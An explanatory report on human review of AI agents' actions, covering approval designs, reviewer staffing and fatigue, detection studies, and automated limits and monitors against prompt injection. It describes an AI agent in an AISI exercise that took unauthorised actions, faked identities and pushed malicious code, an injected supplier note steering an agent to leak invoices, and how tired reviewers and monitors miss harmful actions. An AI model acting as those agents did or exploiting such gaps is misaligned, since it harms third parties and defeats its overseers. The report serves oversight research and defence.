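Tencent, the Chinese technology company, provides one of IMDA's case studies. Its engineers use CodeBuddy, an agent that can plan, write, test and deploy code. The default approvals depend on the operation:

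- CodeBuddy can read files without approval.
- It needs approval to edit files, and the approval lasts for one session.
- It needs approval to run a shell command, and the approval is permanent for that project or command.
- It needs approval for network requests.
- For outside tools, it follows "allow", "ask" and "deny" rules, with an extra trust check the first time it uses a newly connected server.

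Users and organisations can adjust these defaults. A prototype with no access to live systems may need few approvals, while a project that handles passwords or sensitive data needs more. CodeBuddy also explains complicated commands in plain language. In one example, it tells the user that a dense line of code will make a compressed backup of a database, ask for the password and leave the original unchanged.

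Permanent approvals prevent many interruptions, but they also cover later commands that nobody reviews. CodeBuddy therefore monitors commands even after approval. For example, a developer might permanently approve a command that fetches documentation from a website. If a similar command later also tries to create an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can ask again. Salerno and colleagues are more wary of reusing approvals, because someone who repeatedly clicks "yes" may be tired of being asked.

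X0PA sells recruitment software to employers. Its checkpoints follow the stages of hiring, so recruiters and hiring managers decide whom to shortlist and whom to select in the end. They see a matching score and the reasons for each ranking, and can override the AI agent's recommendation. X0PA trains them to look for likely mistakes. The agent may misread an unusual career path or assess somebody with little recorded experience less reliably, and an interview agent may miss aspects of how a candidate communicates.

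Hiring is harder to review than code. An engineer can often test what a command does, but there may be no clear right answer about which candidate to hire. The recruiter also depends on the agent's earlier work. If she looks only at the top 20 candidates, she won't notice that the agent wrongly ranked a strong one 80th. She could check a sample of the lower-ranked candidates, but that would give her more to review. The agent's explanation may also mislead her, since IMDA warns that the reasoning a model writes out may not faithfully explain what it did.

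Both case studies describe sensible designs, but neither includes figures on how often people changed or rejected the agents' proposals.

### How often people intervene in practice

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that in 68% of the pilot and production systems it analyzed, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and in 47% it took fewer than five. The study interviewed 20 teams and received 306 survey responses between April and November 2025. It concentrated on 86 responses about systems in pilot or production use, and the percentages come from the 60 that answered a question about autonomy. Interviewees said they limited the number of steps because of complex problems, unpredictable planning and delays.

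The survey drew its sample largely from professional networks and events, and it is now a year old in a field that has moved quickly. It also measured how soon people intervened, which is little evidence of what they did. "Intervention" could include approving a payment or reading an answer before typing the next question.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls made by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. About 73% of the calls appeared to involve a human in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. The 73% is an upper bound, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. People were involved in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

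These percentages count calls, so an agent that makes thousands of small edits affects them far more than one that makes a few payments. Nearly half the calls involved software engineering. Much more than 0.8% of a refund agent's actions would be irreversible.

Anthropic also studied whole sessions of Claude Code. Newer users let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns (the period from when the agent starts work until it stops) that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. Both changes fit the move towards having a human on the loop, although Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks that need more correction.

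On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. But only 11% of the stops it initiated were to get approval or confirmation before acting, so these stops cannot replace fixed checkpoints. Anthropic collected the data when Claude Code still asked for approval by default. Auto mode is now the default on several plans, so users probably approve fewer individual actions.

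Finding out how much supervision a particular product has can be difficult. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents and found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries.

### How many reviewers does the shop need?

Suppose the shop receives 10,000 refund requests a day and 6% exceed the agent's $200 limit, so people must review 600. At four minutes each, the reviews take 40 hours. If each reviewer has six productive hours a day, the shop needs seven reviewers (40 ÷ 6 = 6.7). It would need 112 reviewers to check every request.

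Seven is the bare minimum. Together they have 42 hours available, so reviews fill 95% of their time. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard formula from queueing theory to show why this causes delays:

Average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × m/C

ρ is the share of the team's capacity in use, m is the average time per review, and C is the team's capacity, here the number of reviewers. The variability of review times, c, is their standard deviation divided by their average. If c is 1, the middle part of the formula equals 1. With seven reviewers, ρ is 40/42, so the first part equals 20 and the average wait is 20 × 4/7, or about 11 minutes. An eighth reviewer would reduce the wait to 2.5 minutes.

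This calculation treats the team as one fast reviewer and assumes requests arrive at random during working hours. A weekend backlog would make the wait longer. Small changes can also overwhelm the team. If one of the seven reviewers is ill, 60 refunds will still be waiting at the end of the day. If the average review takes 12 seconds longer, the team has no spare capacity and the queue will eventually grow without limit.

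Mistakes create further work. Suppose 5% of the reviewers' decisions lead to complaints that each take 20 minutes to resolve. The average case then takes five minutes of staff time instead of four, and the shop needs nine reviewers. Bartolucci and Vivo's model also suggests that a busy team will check fewer cases and spend less time on each one, because each review delays the rest of the queue. A short queue could therefore mean that reviewers have become less careful.

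If the shop's volume grows tenfold, it will have 6,000 reviews a day and need 67 reviewers. It can run more copies of the agents fairly easily, but it must recruit and train 60 more people. If it keeps only the original seven, they will have about 25 seconds for each refund. To give them the full four minutes, the shop could send them only about 0.6% of requests.

### Raising the limit, sampling and reviewing plans

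The shop can review fewer refunds by raising the limit or checking only a sample. The table assumes that half the refunds above $200 are for $300 or less.

| Refunds that people review | Reviews a day at 10,000 requests | Reviewers needed | Reviewers needed at 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All refunds | 10,000 | 112 | 1,112 |
| Those above $200 | 600 | 7 | 67 |
| Those above $300 | 300 | 4 | 34 |
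| One in five of those above $200 | 120 | 2 | 14 |

Raising the limit to $300 would save 20 hours of work a day, and customers would get those refunds sooner. But the shop would pay another 300 refunds a day without review. If they averaged $250 and reviewers would have refused 2% of them, the shop would lose $1,500 a day. The change would save money only if an hour of review cost more than $75. Dishonest customers might also learn the new limit and make more claims just below it.

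Reviewing fewer cases could improve safety if it leaves reviewers less tired. In one of Turan's simulations, reviewers were perfectly reliable for the first 50 actions and then became steadily less so. When they reviewed all 125 actions, 39% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 22% when they reviewed only the riskiest 72%. Turan assumed this pattern of fatigue and did not measure it in people, so the simulation shows only that such a trade-off is possible. An attacker might exploit this fatigue by sending many legitimate claims above the limit before submitting a fraudulent one.

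Checking one in five of the larger refunds would need only two reviewers. However, if 12 of the 600 were improper, the reviewers would catch two or three on a typical day and none on about 7% of days. A sample can help the shop estimate its error rate over several weeks, but it does not stop improper refunds that nobody checks.

Sampling is more useful for actions that would otherwise get no human review. In two of the cases that Pan and colleagues studied, a model rates its confidence in each of the agent's responses. Experts review the low-confidence responses and a random sample of the rest. If the shop hired an eighth reviewer, it could keep checking every refund above $200 and also check 1% of the smaller ones.

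Reviewing a plan instead of each request can save time when many requests have the same cause. Suppose 60 customers claim $340 refunds for chairs from one faulty batch. The manager would need four hours to review the claims separately. She might instead spend 20 minutes reviewing a plan to refund everyone who bought a chair from that batch and sent a photograph of the damage. She might also notice that the batch contained only 50 chairs, which she could easily miss when reviewing claims one at a time.

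Claude Code users rejected plans at a much higher rate, which suggests that people engage more with plans. But they may have rejected many of them because they preferred another approach, not because they had found a danger.

An agent may also depart from an approved plan. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees approved an action, and the agent then did something different. The shop's control layer would have to check that each payment matched the approved batch and amount. It would still rely on the agent to judge the photographs, and a mistake in the plan could affect all 60 refunds.

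Whichever method the shop chooses, it can set a maximum workload in advance. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) recommends setting the number of reviews each person can sustain at each level of risk. When requests exceed that number, the company should slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. The paper also recommends giving reviewers the authority to stop an agent and reverse its actions where possible. It suggests reserving some decisions for people so that reviewers keep their skills. The shop would have to include this extra work when it decides how many people to hire.

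## Do human reviewers catch the errors they are asked to catch?

The shop's staffing figures are based on the assumption that a reviewer who has four minutes for a refund will notice a bad one. Researchers have tested this kind of assumption by showing people faulty AI output and counting the faults they catch. In the experiments most similar to approving an agent's actions, people let through from a quarter to more than four-fifths of the harmful or unwanted requests, and the rate depended heavily on what they could see.

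### Warnings from before AI agents

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more work a machine takes over, the less prepared its operator is to step in. Operators lose their skills through lack of practice and lose track of what the machine is doing. Yet they must take over when something unusual goes wrong, which is when they most need those skills and an understanding of what the machine is doing.

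In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the problems it failed to report, while students without an aid noticed 97%. Some also followed the aid's wrong advice when reliable instruments contradicted it.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. Green wanted agencies to show evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm that depends on it.

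### People as a check on AI advice

Most of the controlled evidence comes from experiments in which a person sees an AI system's recommendation and makes the final decision, as a manager does when an agent proposes a refund. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

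People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were stronger than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54).

Two tasks from one of the experiments show the difference. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. In identifying birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, a refund reviewer is more useful when she has information the agent lacks than when she repeats a check it does better.

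The same pattern appears with newer AI systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 results allowed the second comparison. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work.

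These averages are an imperfect guide to approvals because they measure overall performance, while a company uses an approval checkpoint mainly to stop rare and costly errors. A reviewer who slightly lowered the shop's average accuracy could still be worth employing if she prevented one disastrous payment.

People can also make a good warning system less accurate. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants tried to detect lies with help from a model. The researchers measured how often the people and the model rated a random lie as more suspicious than a random truth, so guessing would score 0.5. The model scored 0.90 alone, but people who saw its judgements scored 0.76. A shop that has a person review suspicious refunds could lose some of its fraud model's accuracy in the same way.

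### Reviewers with preferences of their own

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory AI system. The study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one applicant from each pair.

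The applicants were real people who had already done a task. Job applicants had added up numbers for five minutes, and loan applicants had decided how much of an investment's proceeds to repay. The professionals earned more if they picked applicants who had performed well. Some decided alone, some had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told those with AI advice which kind they had.

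The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic, discriminatory one. Without AI, they favoured women and Germans. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians. They knew the system could discriminate, but this did not lead them to cancel out its effect.

But even when the AI rated one applicant two grades higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more if they had always followed the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, and that they overrode the AI partly to suit their own preferences.

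In follow-up interviews, 13 participants put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. The result applies best to agents that rank people, such as recruitment software, because a reviewer's personal preference can be mistaken for judgement there. Preference has less influence on how reviewers handle an error like a wrong account number, where the main danger is that they miss it.

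### What an approval rate can and cannot show

Companies that run agents usually know how often people approve the agents' requests. Anthropic reported a 93% approval rate for Claude Code in its account of how it built auto mode, and the rate later reached 97%. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

Excellent and useless reviewers can both have high approval rates. If 30 of 1,000 requests are harmful, a perfect reviewer refuses those 30, while a careless one who refuses 30 at random stops about one harmful request on average. Both approve 97% of requests. A rising approval rate is just as ambiguous, since the agent may be improving or the reviewer may be getting tired.

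Researchers have to plant errors to measure how many a reviewer catches. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The drop looks like fatigue, although the people who reached 50 requests may also have been faster clickers from the start. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, because testers missed more than 80% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

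The setting may have made these results worse than they would be at work. The testers were using somebody else's code in a test environment, so they had little to lose and less idea of what was normal. But they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic also published the study to justify replacing manual approval as the default, though it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

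### Reviewing agents in everyday tasks

The people who decided on every action in Yan's experiment did much better, blocking about 60% of the unrequested ones. Only 21% let the assistant post publicly that the user was travelling, and 35% let it read private messages, but 88% let it call the airport to confirm a flight. Many may have welcomed the call, so people probably allowed some of the 40% of unrequested actions they didn't block deliberately.

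Participants in every permission-system group reported a strong sense of control, including the rule-setting group, which blocked the least. A company therefore cannot judge its checkpoints by asking reviewers whether they feel in charge.

Some harmful actions are almost impossible to recognise from the approval request alone. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A malicious note in a supplier's document leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks to send. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so to spot the problem the reviewer would have to know what went into the file several steps earlier.

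Hossain and colleagues had 80 unpaid volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them harmful. With an ordinary prompt that briefly described the next action, participants approved 55% of the harmful requests. They probably became more suspicious than people at work, because harmful requests are much rarer in practice.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people supervising an agent that uses a web browser, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price that it could not find. Three participants noticed this, but none of them reached the correct figure.

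One participant in the same study asked the agent for a pizza and some extras. The agent's log listed three items in the shopping cart, but the browser showed only two. The participant believed the log. Manheim and Homewood argue that oversight depends on understanding a system well enough to detect its failures, and they compare the tools for this to a car's speedometer. An agent's description of its own work is a poor tool for this purpose because the same mistake can affect both.

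The second study used finished tasks, so participants only had to judge whether the answer was right. Many who accepted wrong answers said the agent's steps had seemed reasonable. A sensible process is weak evidence of a correct result, since an agent can visit the right website and still copy the wrong price.

Questioning an agent may not help much either. Players of the game in *RogueAI* (2026) had to identify which AI agent was deceiving them. They succeeded in 235 of 415 sessions, or 56.6%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Asking more questions did not clearly improve their chances. Catching a liar in a game differs from checking a payment, but the result is a reason to give reviewers independent records instead of the agent's answers.

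According to Hossain and colleagues, overseeing an AI agent helped people avoid manipulative website designs in one experiment, but it also narrowed their attention and added to their mental load. In that experiment, described in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), each participant completed eight tasks alone on websites with such designs, and oversaw OpenAI's Operator agent on eight more by watching recordings that they could pause or skip.

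### Does overseeing agents weaken the overseer?

The experiments above last minutes or hours. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends Bainbridge's irony to AI, arguing that the damage grows over months and that the design of agents causes much of it.

Reviewers start to miss errors when they are overloaded. An agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than its user can read them, and she also has her own work to do. Since most requests are routine, she starts to judge them by quick impressions. She also does less of the underlying work herself, so she gradually loses the knowledge she needs to spot mistakes. A beginner who has always used an agent may never acquire that knowledge.

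Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often treat user approval as a sign of success and may train agents on it. If tired reviewers approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, training could produce more of them, which would make careful review even rarer.

Experienced developers who used coding agents assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Other users took fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy. In an early study of essay writing, people who used a language model showed weaker connectivity between brain regions. Programmers have also described supervising agents as dull and hard to concentrate on.

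This evidence supports parts of the argument better than the whole. The developers' shortcuts are directly relevant to agents, but writing essays is very different from approving payments, and a change in brain activity does not measure how many errors a person would catch. None of these studies tested the same reviewers before and after months of approving agent actions. Mitchell and colleagues present the feedback loop as a risk but give no example of a deployed agent that training has changed in this way.

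Fatigue and lost skill also need different remedies, because a tired reviewer may recover after a break, but one who no longer knows how to do the job needs practice.

Mitchell and colleagues propose measures of both kinds, and want companies to combine them:

- **Deliberate friction.** The reviewer records her own decision before seeing the agent's, or answers a question such as what evidence would change her mind.
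- **Fewer, better decisions.** The agent groups related actions for review, and software checks whatever does not need human judgement.
- **Monitoring of the review.** The company tracks whether reviewers speed up, stop disagreeing or stop asking for more information. It also plants known errors, called canaries, to see who catches them.
- **Practice and training.** Reviewers regularly do the task without AI and learn which errors to expect.
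- **Limits on workload.** Breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks keep people alert.
- **Suitable roles.** Reviewers have the relevant expertise, gain nothing from an approval and have no target for the number of cases they clear.

The last of these would be hard to apply to products like Claude Code, where the user is the person who wants the task finished. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance that managers could use for other purposes, and that reviewers may learn to satisfy the measurements. Early evidence also suggests that people dislike interfaces that make them think harder.

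Mitchell and colleagues dispute the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise an action in a plan already running. They also respond to the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They accept that better tools are necessary but argue that no display can help a reviewer who is exhausted or unqualified.

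### When a human reviewer stopped an agent

Human review has prevented harm. In a Parliament Magazine article, researchers who are generally critical of human oversight acknowledge that child welfare staff in the UK corrected bad advice from an algorithm. A more dramatic case came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI models for the government.

In July 2026 AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. The agent created false identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code.

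The maintainer refused. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

The maintainer had an advantage over most people who approve an agent's actions, because the code came from a stranger. *Are You Sure?* (2026) examines what happens when an attacker takes over an agent already working for someone. It argues that a person who delegates a task stops asking whether it is safe and starts asking whether it is done. The maintainer had delegated nothing and was still asking whether the code was safe. A shop manager reviewing her own agent's refunds would have to make an effort to keep asking that question.

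The behaviour began on July 25, and AISI's own staff discovered it on July 28, after general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They did not catch the agent by reviewing its actions. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. The case shows that a reviewer can stop a determined agent, but one success is not enough to estimate how often reviewers would do so.

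### Which changes improve detection?

The best-supported way to help reviewers catch errors is to give them more of the right information. Hossain and colleagues compared four versions of an approval request, with 20 people using each. The second version added the exact details of the tool call to the first. The third also included the user's original instruction and a complete log of earlier events. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but connected them in a statement of what the action would do, such as sending the auditor a file built from raw invoices.

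| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from the extra facts. The final step, from 32.5% to 24.2%, may be due to chance. After statistical adjustment, the estimated gain was 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 19.7. The summary showed no benefit when a violation depended on several linked steps. In those cases, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the summary.

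More information made reviewers slower and more likely to refuse legitimate requests. Suppose the shop's staff review 600 refunds a day, of which 12 are improper. At the rates in the table, moving from the short description to the full log would let them catch about eight of the 12 instead of five, but they would also refuse refunds to 73 honest customers instead of 49. The real rates would differ, because improper refunds are far rarer than the harmful requests in the experiment, but the shop would face the same trade-off.

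Better presentation can also fail in a more worrying way, by making reviewers more confident in the wrong answers they accept. In the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants caught 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the displays, so the comparison is only suggestive. The third study tested a new interface built around requirements and assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

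Explanations of the AI's reasoning have a mixed record. They made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis. In the 2026 one, they were associated with larger gains over people working alone, but that analysis was exploratory and cannot show that the explanations caused them. The researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine found that people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

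Dividing the work looks more promising. The 2026 analysis found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this finding is exploratory too. The shop could let software compare the amount, order number and account, and ask the manager only whether the photograph shows real damage, which she is better placed to judge.

Reducing the number of approval requests did not by itself help people catch more unwanted actions. In a third group in Yan's experiment, a model approved eight actions and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond what the user had asked for. These participants blocked 54% of the unwanted actions, compared with 60% in the group that decided on all 18. The session took only about 11 minutes, so the experiment could not test whether fewer requests would help someone who reviews them all day.

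Anthropic's testers did worse later in their sessions, which makes rest a sensible precaution, but these experiments also did not test whether breaks or rotation help. They did not test whether planted errors make reviewers more alert over time, either. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. Telling reviewers about each planted error they missed would give them at least some of that feedback.

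## How well do automated limits work, and what do they cost?

Reviewers miss many of the errors they are shown, and at full scale they see only a small share of an agent's actions, so software has to handle the rest. In tests published in 2026, enforced limits typically cut the attack success rate from 14–47% to a few per cent or less. The loss in useful work ranged from nothing to more than half of the tasks the agent could otherwise finish.

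### Attacks stopped and tasks completed

Most of these tests use AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark that simulates a bank account, a travel service, an office workspace and the chat program Slack. It has 97 harmless tasks, such as paying a bill described in a file. Another 949 runs combine those tasks with prompt injections. The benchmark scores whether the agent did the user's task and whether the attacker got what they wanted.

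The easiest limit to set is to tell the model the rules, but models don't always obey them. In *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026), models received an explicit list of permitted tools and a ban on all others, yet up to 37% of adversarial attempts succeeded. A separate program that enforced the list blocked every attempt. That result is almost true by definition, since the program checked the same list that defined a violation, but it shows how much the prompt left to the model's discretion.

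Tests of more elaborate limits are more informative because the right answer is less obvious. The main systems work as follows:

- **AgentCap**, which Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, describe, issues a signed, short-lived permission for each tool call. It also checks where sensitive values came from, so an agent may pay a recipient the user named but not one that appears only in an untrusted document.
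- **FORGE**, from Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, records which messages and documents could have influenced an action and applies rules to that history.
- **NOMOS**, from Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, uses a language model once, before deployment, to turn a written company policy into fixed rules.
- **Kairos**, from Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *Kairos*, holds doubtful actions while the agent carries on with a provisional copy of its work. A language model or a person then decides before anything becomes irreversible.
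- **Progent**, from 2025, has a model write a new policy for each user request, which ordinary code enforces.
- **CaMeL**, also from 2025, makes the agent fix its plan before it reads any untrusted data.

| System and agent model | Attacks that succeeded, without and with the system | Change in harmless tasks completed | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCap, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | −3.1 points | Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao |
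| AgentCap, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0.0% | −7.2 points | Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao |
| FORGE, GPT-4o | 14.1% → 0.9% | −21.2 points | Palumbo and colleagues |
| NOMOS, Gemma 4 26B (banking tasks only) | 46.5% → 0.0% | −8.3 points | Yu and colleagues |
| Kairos, GPT-4.1 | 47.0% → 2.7% | +2.4 points | Hempel and colleagues |
| Progent, GPT-4.1 | 47.0% → 11.5% | −4.5 points | Hempel and colleagues |
| CaMeL, GPT-4.1 | 47.0% → 0.2% | −44.7 points | Hempel and colleagues |

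These rows are not directly comparable. FORGE started from a lower attack rate because its agent already used a simple defence that repeats the user's request after each tool result. Developers also ran most of the tests of their own systems, and results for the same system can differ widely when others test it. Progent reduced useful work by about 3 points in its developers' test and 4.5 in Hempel and colleagues', but by about 13 in Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's and 16.7 on the banking tasks that Yu and colleagues ran. The agent models differed, which probably explains some of the spread.

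Benchmarks also make policies look more effective than they would be in real use. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao froze AgentCap's policies before testing, but they had written them from the benchmark's tool descriptions and its list of user tasks, and no company has a complete list of what its users will ask for.

Real attackers adjust when something blocks them. When an attacker rewrote its injections to beat Kairos, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, compared with 52.4% against an undefended agent. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that checks every call just before it runs. The system had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons across eight benchmarks and tied for lowest in 14, while losing at most three points of useful work. A small adaptive search failed on all 30 of its targets, but 30 is too few to rule out a success rate of several per cent.

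### Why CaMeL stops almost everything and finishes less

CaMeL splits the agent into two models. One, the planner, reads only the user's request and writes a short program that lists the tool calls. The other reads emails and documents but cannot call tools. Software runs the program and tracks where each value came from, so hostile text in an email might distort a summary but cannot add a payment to the plan.

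The planner has to write that program before seeing any data, which is awkward when the next step depends on what the agent finds. According to Yu and colleagues, CaMeL's developers reported a modest drop in their main configuration, from 84% of tasks completed to 77%, and drops of 3 to 32 points across six models. Later tests found lower completion rates. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, compared with 59 for the system that paper introduces. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) found that switching on CaMeL's policy checks reduced completion to 18 of 48 tasks.

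Some of this loss comes from the test conditions, because Hempel and colleagues ran every defence without a person who could approve a blocked action. In practice, a user could allow some of the blocked tasks to finish, but only by answering more approval requests.

A strict layer also blocks less harmless work when it can hold actions for a later decision instead of refusing them. Hempel and colleagues ran a version of Kairos that refused every action not approved under its policy, and it completed 42.7% of harmless tasks. Holding those actions under the same policy raised the figure to 85.1%, with no measurable rise in successful attacks. Holding worked less well on longer, open-ended tasks under attack. The success rate fell to 90% of its usual level for tasks that had to continue past one held action, and to 62% for those that continued past two or more.

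CaMeL seems to reduce the performance of stronger models less. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested it with its policy checks off on a benchmark of industrial maintenance work divided among several agents. CaMeL lowered scores by 21.6 points on average across five models, but by 13.4 for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, however, attacks rarely succeeded against those two models even without CaMeL. The success rate was 0.0% against GPT-5.5 and 1.5% against Fable 5, compared with 36.1% against the older GPT-4.1. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that the benchmark's attacks may be too weak for newer models, since large adaptive tests have found successful attacks against every frontier model they covered.

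In the same experiment, 0.2% of attacks still succeeded when each agent was protected separately, because one agent could pass text from a document to the next, which treated it as an instruction from its user. This matters for the online shop, with its planning and executing agents. A version that sends instructions and data through separate channels stopped every attack, but it reduced useful work on the maintenance benchmark by about three more points.

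### When limits improve the work

Limits can also help an agent do its job. Yu and colleagues tested NOMOS on simulated airline customer service, where the agent must follow a written policy. The NOMOS rules cut the share of the agent's booking changes that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6%. The most common violation without the rules was making a change the customer had not confirmed. The improvement is still large under a looser reading of the policy, in which one "yes" covers several announced changes and the violation rate without the rules is 36.8%.

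The agent also completed more tasks, 47.6% instead of 39.2%. That difference could be due to chance, but the gain was clear when the agent had to succeed on the same task two, three or four times in a row. A forbidden change often ruins a booking, so blocking it gives the agent another chance to get the task right. The agent made only a third as many changes as before, but most of the earlier changes were violations.

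Palumbo and colleagues found something similar with three stronger models. FORGE raised average success from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. In a separate system for researching drug side effects, agents made 40 unauthorised look-ups of official drug data in 15 trials without FORGE and none in 15 trials with it. The agents using FORGE still reached the correct answer in every trial.

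Automated limits do the most damage when legitimate tasks look like attacks. If users often ask an agent to "do what the email says", a rule against acting on anything found in an email will block much of its work. Yu and colleagues saw losses of up to 76 points in one part of AgentDojo, and traced nearly all of the loss under NOMOS to tasks that required the agent to act on something it found by reading.

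Computing time is a minor problem by comparison. A check took about 3 microseconds in NOMOS and less than 0.2 milliseconds in AgentCap, in line with Tallam's measurements. The delay comes from blocked agents reconsidering and trying another approach. FORGE's median authorisation took less than a millisecond in the customer-service tests, but the average AgentDojo run lengthened from 5.9 to 7.7 seconds. Systems that consult extra models also use more tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge. Kairos used 17.7% more on harmless runs, while CaMeL reported nearly three times as many.

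### A second model as monitor

Fixed rules can check only the conditions someone has written down. A second AI model can assess whether an instruction to "clean up old branches" was meant to include branches other people are using, but it is slower than fixed rules and its mistakes are harder to predict.

On the airline tasks, Yu and colleagues compared NOMOS's fixed rules with a model that read the whole conversation before each change. Task success was about the same, but runs with the model took 74% longer. With a smaller model that a company could run on its own machines, task success fell well below that of the rules.

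The most detailed figures on a monitor in real use come from Anthropic and cover its classifier for Claude Code. A fast first stage blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second stage rechecks whatever the first flagged.

| Test set | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, from 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Harmful actions missed, from 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
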